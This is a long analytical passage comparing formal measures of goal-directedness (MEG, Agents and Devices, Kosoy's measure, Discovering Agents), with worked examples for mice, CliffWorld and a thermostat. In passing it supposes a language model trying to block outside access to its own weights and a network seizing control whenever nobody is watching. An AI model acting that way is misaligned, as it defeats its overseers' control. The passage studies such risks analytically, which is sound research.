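### What MacDermott and colleagues prove

The list is that short because MEG doesn't change when someone multiplies all the utilities by the same non-zero number or adds a constant to them. The set of most random policies is the same whether the cheese counts for one point or two, so MEG passes the order test on this point. This is an advance on a common shortcut in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer what an agent wants from what it does. The shortcut is to put the utilities into the formula above with β fixed at 1. For a mouse that always goes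 to the cheese, the average log-probability is then −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, although the mouse's behaviour is the same.

MEG also has fixed bounds. It is never below 0, because the uniformly random policy is always one of the candidates and the best candidate must predict at least as well. It is never above the sum of log |D| over all the decisions. A system reaches the upper bound if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. If one of four options is best, an optimal system scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If two are tied for best, the best prediction divides its probability between them, and an optimal system scores only ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies would have achieved it.

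The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, which makes comparisons between systems less reliable. A mouse that makes a single turn and always gets it right scores 0.69, which is 100% of its maximum. A mouse that makes ten such turns and gets each right with probability 0.8 scores 1.93, which is 28% of its maximum of 6.93. The second mouse has a higher total score but a lower share of its maximum. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, which favours using the total. Someone who wants to know how strongly a goal governs each choice would prefer the share.

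The score also depends on how the observer divides up the options. Suppose the model includes three different ways of not going to the cheese. A mouse that goes to the cheese half the time and splits the other half evenly among the three now scores 0.14, whereas with two options it would have scored 0. The score rises because the random baseline gives each option the same probability, so its probability of going to the cheese falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

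If a system's decisions have no causal influence on a target, its MEG for that target is 0. This third result is the most useful against the universal objection. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random policy with that utility is the uniform one, which predicts behaviour no better than chance. For the same reason, a system's MEG for the all-zero reward function that Abel and colleagues mention is 0, even though that function fits every behaviour.

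The last main result compares nearer goals with more distant ones. Suppose a mouse wants cheese only in order to survive the winter, and its turn affects its survival only through whether it gets the cheese. Then its MEG for getting the cheese is at least as high as its MEG for surviving. The proof gives each nearer outcome the average utility of what follows from it. If the mouse survives with probability 0.9 when it gets the cheese and 0.3 when it doesn't, a utility of 1 for survival becomes 0.9 for cheese and 0.3 for no cheese. A mouse that wants to survive will choose as if it had these utilities for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we needn't look arbitrarily far into the future for evidence of goal-directedness.

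The theorem requires the nearer variable to carry all the influence. The square where the mouse ends up also lies between its turn and the cheese, but a mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0 for the square, because it ends up on the left and the right equally often. Which square it needs depends on where the cheese is. The theorem also works in only one direction, so a high score for cheese doesn't show that the mouse wants anything beyond the cheese, such as to survive the winter.

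### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The agent gains 10 points for stepping on the goal square, loses 10 for stepping on a cliff square, and loses 1 for stepping anywhere else.

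A series of moves requires a version of the formula for β that works backwards from the last step and values each move by what is likely to follow if later choices are also imperfect. The algorithm finds the best β by raising it when the actual policy has higher expected utility than the predicted one and lowering it when the actual policy has lower expected utility. When the goal is unknown, a small neural network supplies the utility of each square, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This search can get stuck on a utility function that isn't the best available, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

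One experiment varied how easy the goal was to reach, by extending the goal region from one square to four along the top row and the last column. The policy was optimal each time.

| Squares in goal region | MEG, utility known | MEG, utility unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

When the utility is known, the score roughly halves as the goal becomes easier, though it rises a little from three squares to four. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger number of policies that do well. When the utility is unknown, the score stays between about 32 and 35. The optimal policy goes to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the true reward does. In the first row, the true reward scores 37.8 but the search found only 34.3, so the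 search either could not represent the true reward or failed to find the best-scoring utility function.

The other experiment varied how well the agent played. With probability ε it made a random move, and otherwise it made the best one.

| Probability of a random move (ε) | MEG, utility known | MEG, utility unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
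| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both columns fall almost to zero when behaviour is nearly random. This is a good result for the zero test, because even a search through many utility functions finds almost no goal-directedness in such behaviour.

The size of the known-utility scores is more surprising. An agent that makes the best move at least nine times in ten scored only 2.4, whereas the optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8. This is probably because MEG's most random policies often make mistakes that lose little utility and rarely make ones that lose a lot. An agent that moves at random one time in ten is as likely to blunder beside the cliff as when it is safe. Its average utility therefore matches that of a much more random policy, which predicts the agent's many good moves poorly.

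If so, the ranking of imperfect systems depends partly on an assumption about how agents go wrong. Abel and colleagues list maximum entropy among the extra principles that narrow down the possible goals, and they consider the choice of such a principle arbitrary. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because there is a good argument for assuming as little as possible. But a real system's mistakes needn't follow the maximum-entropy pattern.

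### Which variables count

MEG does not rule out Shah's tailor-made utility function from *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* if the target variables include the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, given a wide enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They therefore think that calculating a language model's MEG for the text it outputs would not be very informative.

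Their remedy is to choose target variables that exclude the actions, such as the agent's position on a grid. A robot that only twitches then scores 0 for the temperature of the room, which its twitches don't affect. But a variable that excludes the actions can still record their effects. Suppose the robot has a pen attached and the target variable is the line on the floor. A utility function that gives 1 to exactly the line the robot draws, and 0 to every other line, predicts every twitch, so the robot gets the maximum score. To exclude this goal, we would have to use coarser variables or penalise complicated utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty as an alternative approach, but it would bring back the question of which goals count as simple.

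If the chosen variables leave out something that a system works hard towards, its score may be misleadingly low. Coarse variables can also give a different score from fine ones. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend reading MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and they warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals. This reading is sensible, but it weakens the analogy between goal-directedness and mass, because an object's mass doesn't depend on which of its effects somebody decided to record.

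The score also depends on the situations the system meets. Suppose two robots have the same program except for their first move, which takes one into a maze with hundreds of junctions and the other into an empty room where nothing it does matters. The first can score hundreds of nats for finding the exit, while the second scores almost none. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of nearly identical policies can differ arbitrarily. They suggest that deliberately changing the environment and checking whether the supposed goal still predicts the behaviour might separate true goals from ones that merely happened to fit.

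MEG was inspired by an earlier method by Kenton and colleagues which, unlike MEG, considers how a system adapts when its environment changes. However, the earlier method gives only a yes-or-no answer, and someone has to label certain variables as "mechanisms" that govern how the others behave. MacDermott and colleagues point out that in the mouse example, the method identifies an agent when the model includes these labels and none when it doesn't, although both models describe the same mouse. MEG gives the same score for both models, so it removes one arbitrary choice, but we learn less from it about what the mouse would do elsewhere.

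### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes the sharpest criticism of MEG, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Rajcic and Søgaard use a mouse to stand in for a language model that might be trying to block outside access to its own weights, and they change the mouse's world in several ways to make MEG give odd results.

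In one version of the example, there is no cheese. All strategies are then equally good at getting it, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. The result about causal influence implies the opposite, since every strategy scores 0. They reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available in that world, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But a score of 0 means that none of them is goal-directed towards it at all. The reply would work only if we divided each score by its maximum, which is undefined here because both are 0.

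The case does show a real limitation of MEG, which can detect a desire only where the system can affect whether it is satisfied. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of a grid without cheese scores 0 for getting cheese, just like a mouse that dislikes it. The same problem arises with the cat at an empty mousehole.

Another version replaces the mouse with a stone. A stone can't move, so it trivially does the best it can, and one might worry that it therefore counts as craving cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the result about influence may already deal with this. The upper bound also rules this out, because a stone has only one option, so its score can be at most ln 1 = 0.

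Rajcic and Søgaard's more interesting example replaces the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it turns. They doubt that the result about influence helps here, because the mouse does make choices, and these lead to different states with the same utility. In its strict form, the result applies only if the diagram has no path of arrows from the decision to the utility, and someone might draw one. But the proof requires only that all policies have the same expected utility, which is true here, so the mouse scores 0 for ending up in the black hole. If the target also includes which side the mouse fell in from, a mouse that always turns left scores 0.69, but this is evidence that it prefers the left, not black holes.

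Granularity is a much harder problem. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, wants to eat it now or only to secure it for later, or just wants to stop being hungry. More generally, they ask how to tell a goal with a given list of conditions from a goal with one more condition. The result about influence doesn't help, because the mouse influences all these outcomes. If two goals predict the same choices in the situations observed, MEG gives them the same score. If their predictions differ, the higher score may still go to the wrong goal. In CliffWorld, the agent had a reward for reaching any of four squares, but the best-fitting utility function rewarded only the nearest ones.

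Experiments could answer many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions. We can swap the cheese for a different piece, or feed the mouse beforehand, and see whether it still runs. Each experiment rules out some candidate goals, but none leaves only one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, which it considers unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. The agent must maximise its utility perfectly and keep the same goal in every new environment, and the experimenter must be able to observe everything and design the environments. Granularity is therefore a serious objection to using MEG to find out *which* goal a system has, but a weaker objection to the claim that some goal predicts the system's behaviour well.

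Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG assumes a single agent in a world that doesn't react to it. In their example, two mice on the grid each choose a move in response to the other's, so the arrows in the diagram form a loop and the probabilities no longer factorise. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If the second mouse's behaviour is fixed and it reacts only to earlier moves, we can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment and calculate MEG as usual. This fails when each mouse adjusts its strategy to the other's, as bluffing opponents do.

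They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reveals only how well a system fits a modelling framework, not any underlying property of the system. The problems of granularity and of choosing variables support that conclusion at least partly, but the cases of the missing cheese, the stone and the black hole don't, because MEG handles them correctly. A score that depends on a framework can also still be a fact about the system. Given the grid, the cheese and the list of options, the 80% mouse scores 0.19, and nobody can raise that score by describing the mouse more generously. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about AI systems and human override, similarly treats formal measures of this kind as an answer to the worry that ascribing goals is mere interpretation, because they make the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. This is a fair defence of MEG's precision,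 but it doesn't settle which candidate goals to state.

### Looking inside, and looking past chance

MacDermott and colleagues suspected that studying a network's internal workings might overcome some of these problems, since it could show which variables the network is directed towards. They planned to calculate MEG for utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. They left a version that covers deliberate changes to the environment for later work. Their experiments ran on a laptop, but they warned that the calculation may be intractable for large systems. Calculating MEG also requires being able to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of a system's behaviour are not enough.

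Later work, in 2025 and 2026, has mostly taken other directions. Everitt and colleagues (2025) developed a separate measure that compares a language model's performance with what its capabilities would allow. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites MEG but looks directly for internal representations relevant to the goal, without assuming any particular reward structure.

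Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a network will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for a reliable result, the classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that many different sets of weights can realise the same goal, though they concede that a flaw in the classifier may explain the result. The test is quite limited. It used raw weights, whereas most attempts to find goals inside a network use its activations, the values it computes as it processes an input. The networks also only sorted data points into categories, which is very different from pursuing an outcome over many steps.

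Even with the right variables, a high MEG may mean little, because a marble can score as high as a mouse. If we treat the movement of the marble in treacle at each moment as a choice between left, right and staying put, and suppose that its goal is to be as low as possible, that goal predicts every movement and the marble gets the maximum score. A mouse that makes the same number of three-way choices, all of them correct, scores no higher. MEG doesn't require the marble to really choose. The decision variables are a hypothesis that the observer supplies, and the only test of that hypothesis is whether it predicts better than chance. MEG doesn't compare it with gravity and friction, which predict the marble's path just as well.

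## Comparing a goal description with a mechanical description

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, so a goal can predict behavior much better than chance and still predict it worse than a mechanical rule. Suppose a cleaning robot turns right at each of 100 junctions, and its charger lies to the right at 80 of them. The loss of a prediction, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Guessing all 100 turns at random gives a loss of 100 × ln 2 ≈ 69.3 nats. Assuming that the robot wants to reach its charger, and usually turns toward it, lowers the loss to 50.0 nats, so the robot has a MEG of 19.3 nats. But the rule that the robot always turns right predicts every turn with no loss beyond the few nats needed to state the rule.

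A high score measured against chance therefore means that the goal helps us predict, while a high score measured against the best mechanical description means that we would predict less well without the goal. The second claim is much stronger, and closer to what people usually mean when they say that something is pursuing an outcome.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation, and MacDermott and colleagues consider it the closest work to their own. It starts from Dennett's contrast between the intentional stance and the physical stance, in which we predict a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the paper, a device is a system described directly by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent is a system described by the function it optimises. Any system can be described both ways, so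 an observer has to decide which description to prefer.

The observer considers whole families of descriptions at once. A mixture is a weighted average of the predictions of every member of a family:

M_d(record) = Σ w_d · d(record) for devices,
M_g(record) = Σ w_u · π_u(record) for agents.

Here d(record) is the probability that device d gives to the recorded actions, π_u is a near-optimal policy for the utility function u, and the weights in each family sum to 1. A family can't win merely by containing a rule for everything, because each rule then has a tiny weight. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

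P(agent | record) = M_g ÷ (M_d + M_g).

Each nat by which the agent mixture costs less than the device mixture multiplies the odds of an agent by about 2.72.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a system can move in four directions. A device responds only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). That makes 24 situations and 4²⁴ fixed rules, which is more than 10¹⁴. The device mixture also allows for deviations from a rule, and in effect it learns from earlier moves. If the system has been in a situation n times and made a certain move there k times, the mixture predicts that move with probability (k + 1) ÷ (n + 4). The first move in a new situation has a log loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, the same as random guessing. If the first six moves in a situation are identical, their total loss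 is only 4.43 nats, compared with 8.32 for random guessing.

The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, a planner computes the fastest moves from every cell. The mixture assumes that the system makes one of these moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and it averages over all values of ε. If there is only one fastest move at each step, describing a perfect run of 30 steps takes ln 4 nats for the choice of balloon and ln 31 for the unknown ε, or 4.8 nats in total. Each step at which two moves are equally fast adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

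| Trajectory | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | almost 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | almost 1 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | almost 0 |
| Changing balloons on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost 1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

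The circling system is a clear device. A small loop in open space involves four situations about six times each, which would cost about 17.7 nats, close to the figure in the table. No balloon explains it, and the agent mixture does even worse than guessing, which costs 34.7 nats for 25 steps. Orseau and colleagues find the wall-follower more tempting, because one might say that it wants to avoid walls. A simple rule about turning when there is a wall in front removes the temptation. (The paper also prints a difference of 17.24 nats for this trajectory, although its two costs differ by 25.46. The verdict is the same either way.)

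The probabilities don't measure how goal-directed each system is. The system that took the slow route used 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds that it is an agent are about 98,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the system that went straight to its balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the poor route. That is a good reason to be confident that the system was heading there, but not to think that it pursued its goal more single-mindedly.

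The random walk shows another limit of the method. Guessing the 100 moves at random has a log loss of 138.6 nats, lower than that of either mixture, so both descriptions predict the moves worse than guessing does. Bayes' rule still gives the device a probability of 0.92 because it compares only these two descriptions.

### How the verdict can flip

The system that changed balloons on the way counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allow for changes of mind. Their prior lets the system switch to a different goal at any step, with a probability that falls over time. If the system has to keep one goal throughout, the agent description takes 92.14 nats, and the device description is shorter by nearly 28 nats instead of longer by 34. Allowing for switches is sensible, since people do change their minds halfway, but here an assumption about how agents behave reverses the verdict on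 the same behaviour.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) builds this dependence into its definition of an "as-if agent". A system is an as-if agent only relative to a formal theory of rationality and the beliefs and goals supplied to it. The paper adopts a theory that treats the agent as trying to maximise the probability of a single goal event. Orseau and colleagues use another, on which a disastrous mistake is as likely as a small one, and MEG uses a third theory.

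The verdict can also change with the length of the record. Suppose devices can respond to the cell they are in, and a system keeps walking the same 20-cell path to a balloon. At 10 of the cells two moves are equally fast, and the system always makes the same one. The first run takes about 11 nats under the goal description and about 28 under the mechanical one, because every cell is new. But the goal description never predicts which of two equally fast moves the system will make, which adds 6.9 nats on every run, while the mechanical description's predictions improve as the runs accumulate. After 20 runs the totals are about 146 nats for the goal description and 150 for the mechanical one. After 30 they are 216 and 172, so the system now counts as a device rather than an agent, though its behavior hasn't changed.

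An observer would learn more by starting the system from an unfamiliar cell than by watching another hundred runs from familiar ones, because only the goal description predicts what the system will do there. Orseau and colleagues' formulas can handle the record of such a run, but they don't include a rule for choosing where to start the system.

### Simplicity priors

With four balloons, nobody has to decide which goals are simple. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues propose weighting each description by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits when written as a program. This is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which covers every rule a computer can follow and favours short ones.

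This comparison is also the most principled answer to the claim that everything has a goal. Shah's tailor-made utility function for an irregularly twitching robot takes at least as long to state as the twitches. As with Yudkowsky's coin tosses, the goal fits the behavior perfectly but does not shorten its description.

Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path directly. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. It plays well even without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The goal doesn't predict the network's particular mistakes, so the list would be the better description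 of a long enough record, like the rule for the repeated path, but that record would have to be enormous.

The thermostat lies between these two, "on the knife edge". "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes a device, "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes an agent, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. If they also predict equally well, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is about one half. In the usual form of the graded reply, thermostats merely score low, but here the thermostat scores well above the wall-follower and is a borderline case because the evidence doesn't favour either description.

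However, the universal prior limits how strongly a record can favor an agent over a device. For any goal, the device mixture includes a program that combines that goal with a general-purpose planner. If the planner is c bits long, describing an agent as a device takes at most c more bits than describing it as an agent, no matter how long the record is. The odds of an agent can therefore never exceed 2^c to 1. With c = 10, the limit is 1,024 to 1. In a programming language with a built-in planning command, c would be close to 0, and no system could be much more likely to be an agent than a device. The limit thus depends on the choice of language, which nothing about the system determines.

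Orseau and colleagues also consider the speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. Planning is slow, so a device description that contains a planner gets less weight. Agent descriptions aren't penalized for planning time, which creates the opposite problem. If any device can also be represented as an agent, everything may look like an agent. To counter this, Orseau and colleagues suggest changing the weight of a goal from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ, which doubles its penalty in bits.

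The factor of two is only an example, but the choice of factor matters. Suppose a goal takes 40 bits to state, a mechanical description takes 70, and both predict the behaviour perfectly. Without the extra penalty for planning, the goal description is 30 bits shorter. With a factor of 1.5 it is 10 bits shorter, and with a factor of 2 it is 10 bits longer. A simplicity prior deals convincingly with the twitching robot, whose goal is as long as its whole behaviour. It is much less reliable for systems in the middle of the scale, whose ranking can depend on the size of the penalty chosen for planning.

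### Kosoy's measure

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy also uses description length, but weighs it against performance instead of prediction. *PreDCA*, a summary of her proposal for an AI that works out who its user is and helps them, gives the measure in two parts. For a utility function U, let

g(U) = −log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well on U as the system's own policy).

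g(U) is Yudkowsky's optimisation power for a candidate goal U, with policies in place of outcomes. The system's agency is g(U) − K(U), where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The probability of each candidate goal is proportional to 2^(g(U) − K(U)).

Suppose only one policy in 2⁴⁰ gets a robot out of a maze as fast as its own policy does, which is worth 40 bits. Stating the goal "get out as fast as possible" takes 25 bits, so the robot scores 40 − 25 = 15 bits. Now suppose a system twitches 30 times, each time in one of two directions, with no pattern. A goal made to fit that exact sequence is worth 30 bits but takes about 30 bits to state, so the score is about 0. *PreDCA* applies the same reasoning to a table, which perfectly achieves the goal of being that exact table. Stating that goal in full takes far too many bits for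 the table to count as an agent.

Whether the goal of getting out of a maze should count as 25 bits still depends on the programming language. To make this matter less, *Goals and short descriptions* suggests comparing the complexity of a goal with the size of the environment. A maze-solver's reward function only has to recognise the exit, so the same short program works in mazes of any size. If the number of two-way junctions grows from 40 to 400, a list of the right turns becomes ten times as long while the description of the goal stays the same, and a difference of a few bits between languages hardly affects the result.

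But some mechanical rules don't get longer as the maze gets larger either. If all the walls connect, anyone who keeps a hand on the right-hand wall will eventually get out. A wall-follower's score depends on how we draw the random policies. If every table of turns is equally likely, few policies get out of a large maze and the wall-follower scores highly. If short programs are more likely, many random policies will include its rule, and it scores little or nothing.

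Another version of Kosoy's measure, which counts only description length, supports the second answer. Roughly, a system has a goal-directedness of g only if every policy that does as well takes at least g bits more to describe than the goal and the system's beliefs combined. So the task has to be hard enough that no short rule performs as well. This deals with the cleaning robot and the wall-follower. Unfortunately, a program that tries every plan and carries out the best one could still score close to zero because it is very short, even though it would pursue its goal more effectively than anything else.

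In the discussion of *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, Kosoy accepts that a policy may optimise strongly and yet have a short description. She therefore expects the version that counts only length to be a toy model, and she wants a realistic one to count computation too. A policy that tries every plan would then score highly, as it should, because it uses a lot of computation to pursue a simple goal. Her first definition already counted computation. It added up a program's length, the logarithm of its running time and the memory it needs, each multiplied by a weight. Somebody has to choose these weights, much as Orseau and colleagues have to choose the penalty on goals.

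Kosoy's measure is more useful than theirs to anyone worried about powerful systems, because systems score higher on it for success that is harder to achieve. It can therefore rank two systems even when both are certainly agents. *PreDCA* relies on this when it suggests looking for a user whose g falls within the human range, which would exclude a superintelligence posing as the user.

### Agents as systems that adapt

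Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, call a system an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. They reject scoring a record of behaviour. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and because of ice, the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability only 0.75. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Going left becomes the better choice if the experimenter either moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. A mouse that learns of the change and switches sides was going right *because* that led to cheese.

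They make two objections to Orseau and colleagues. The first is that if a system only ever makes a single two-way choice, its policy already has a very short description, so no goal can compress it. This is correct, although it matters little for systems that act many times. The second is that a record of behaviour can't show whether a system aims at an outcome or is optimal by accident. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe but wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

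The rock is a weak counterexample, because "it stays where it is" is at least as short as any goal we could give it. A clockwork toy that can only trace the 20-cell path to the balloon is a stronger one. On its first run, it produces the same record as a system that plans its route, so it gets the same score, even though it would keep tracing that path if someone moved the balloon.

By this definition a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is too cold, and the room will get colder. This is a better reason for excluding thermostats than most, because the condition follows from Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent, and Kenton and colleagues didn't choose it just to keep thermostats out. Anyone can also test it by replacing the heater.

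However, the exclusion depends on where we draw the boundary. If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. They see this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The point is fair for thermostats, but in such cases it is mainly the designer who adapts, and the same argument applies to doorstops, whose makers would have chosen a different shape if floors were more slippery.

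A small change to the thermostat also brings back the low-bar objection. Suppose it has one more rule: if the room gets colder while the output is on, reverse the output. The thermostat now copes with the swapped heater, so we must either call it an agent or say that the extra rule was always part of its policy and the policy never changed. The same uncertainty affects trained networks. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) would change their policy only after retraining, so the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't. Yet a finished language model can read that two buttons have swapped functions and press the other one. Whether this is adaptation or a fixed policy responding to a new input depends on how we describe the model.

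A yes-or-no definition also doesn't measure how much a system adapts. The mouse and a firm that changes its prices when its customers change both qualify, and so might the improved thermostat, though it copes with only one kind of change. A graded version could count the changes a system adapts to, but someone would have to decide which changes to include and how much each one matters. The test can still help an observer distinguish between candidate goals that fit a network's existing record equally well. But a network that fails the test isn't necessarily safe, because a fixed policy of seizing control whenever nobody is watching would do the same damage whether or not the network could adapt.

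## The thermostat's score on each scale

The usual graded reply assumes that thermostats score low, which we can check by calculating their scores. Our example is a thermostat that works faultlessly in a draughty house and keeps the living room close to 20 °C. We calculated the figures below from the published formulas, using simple assumptions about the house, and they do not appear in the papers. The exact values matter less than the factors that determine them.

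### Optimisation power and basins

Suppose that without the thermostat, the room would end each hour at any of 40 one-degree steps with equal probability, whatever its temperature an hour earlier. Two of these steps are in the band the thermostat maintains, and the other 38 are equally bad. The thermostat always brings the room into the band, so its optimisation power is log₂(40 ÷ 2) ≈ 4.32 bits an hour. The disturbances are independent from hour to hour, so the bits add up.

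A chess player who makes 40 moves in a game, always choosing the single best of 30 legal moves, would score 40 × log₂ 30 ≈ 196 bits relative to random play. The thermostat passes this total after 46 hours. In a year it scores about 37,900 bits, the same as about 193 such games. If we subtract the average score each would get by chance, the thermostat needs 47 hours instead of 46.

The house's insulation affects the score more than this correction does. In a well-insulated house, the temperature might drift to one of only five steps in an hour, two of them in the band. The same thermostat then scores log₂(5 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.32 bits an hour and takes about six days to match the chess player's score.

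On Flint's basins-of-attraction measure, the thermostat scores 4.32 bits for a basin of 40 steps and a target of two, however long it runs. This is a low score, but the ranking is unreliable, since the ball in the valley scored higher, at 10.

### MEG

Suppose the thermostat decides every ten minutes whether the heater should be on, and exactly one of the two choices brings the room closer to 20 °C. Each correct choice scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the maximum for a binary decision under MacDermott and colleagues' measure. After 55 correct choices, or a little over nine hours, the thermostat's total is 38.1 nats, more than the 37.8 nats of the optimal policy for a single goal square in CliffWorld. The CliffWorld agent that made a random move one time in ten scored only 2.4 nats, which the thermostat exceeds after four correct choices.

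A decision adds nothing to the thermostat's score when either choice would do equally well. The score, measured in nats, therefore rises faster in changeable weather than on a mild day, although the thermostat's mechanism is the same.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues placed the thermostat on the borderline between agents and devices without calculating a probability. Their formulas give a probability if we specify a record of decisions and a list of candidate goals. Suppose the record contains 100 correct decisions, half made when the room was too cold and half when it was too warm, and the two candidate goals are to keep the temperature near the setting and to keep it away from the setting.

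The goal description gives this record a probability of 1/101. Oddly, the second goal fits as well as the first. The formula averages over every possible error rate, including 100%, and a system that wants to get away from 20 °C but always makes the wrong choice behaves exactly like one that wants to stay there. (If the second goal fitted half the decisions instead of none, the result below would be 93% instead of 96%.)

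The mechanical description learns separately what the thermostat does in each of the two situations. Fifty identical choices in one situation have a probability of 1/51, so the whole record has a probability of 1/51² = 1/2,601. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is

(1/101) ÷ (1/101 + 1/2,601) ≈ 0.96.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the mechanical description has a separate unknown error rate for each situation and the goal description has only one. It is fairer if the possible devices are the four fixed rules that assign "on" or "off" to "too cold" and "too warm", also with a single unknown error rate. The correct rule and its opposite then each give the record a probability of 1/101, and the other two give it almost zero. The average over the four rules is 1/202, and the probability of an agent falls to 67%.

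Now suppose we consider eight goals, and each of the six new ones, such as burning as much fuel as possible, fits only half the decisions. The goal description then gives the record a probability of 1/404. With the four fixed rules as the alternative, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 33%.

| Mechanical description | Two candidate goals | Eight candidate goals |
|---|---|---|
| Learns each situation separately | 96% | 87% |
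| Four fixed rules | 67% | 33% |

The thermostat does the same thing in all four cases. With a longer record, both figures in the top row would approach 100%, but the bottom row would not change. So "knife edge" is a good description, but which side the thermostat falls on depends on the goals and rules an observer happens to write down.

Kosoy's measure, which subtracts the length of the goal from the rarity of the performance, can also give the thermostat a low or high score, depending on what counts as a random policy. If a random policy is one of the same four fixed rules, one in four does as well as the thermostat, which is worth 2 bits. The goal surely takes more than 2 bits to state, so the thermostat scores below zero. But if a random policy can choose afresh at each of the 100 decisions, only one in 2¹⁰⁰ does as well. If the goal takes 20 bits to state, the thermostat then scores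 80 bits, far above the 15 of the robot that found its way out of a maze.

### Totals and rates

Much of the thermostat's score comes from adding up results over time. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrates the problem with a machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states. Solving it once scores 3 bits and solving it twice scores 6, but it seems strange to call the machine more powerful because someone gave it the puzzle again. The commenter suggests distinguishing the optimisation a system has exerted from the amount we should expect it to exert in one run.

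There is a good reason to add the bits up, though, because if a system controls two independent things, its score for both together should be the sum of its scores for each. Yudkowsky describes both ways of counting, using the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their optimisation once, but the program has to optimise in every game. He adds that when an obvious program produces many solutions, people find all the solutions together no more impressive than writing the program. By that standard, a thermostat's 37,900 bits a year count for no more than its design.

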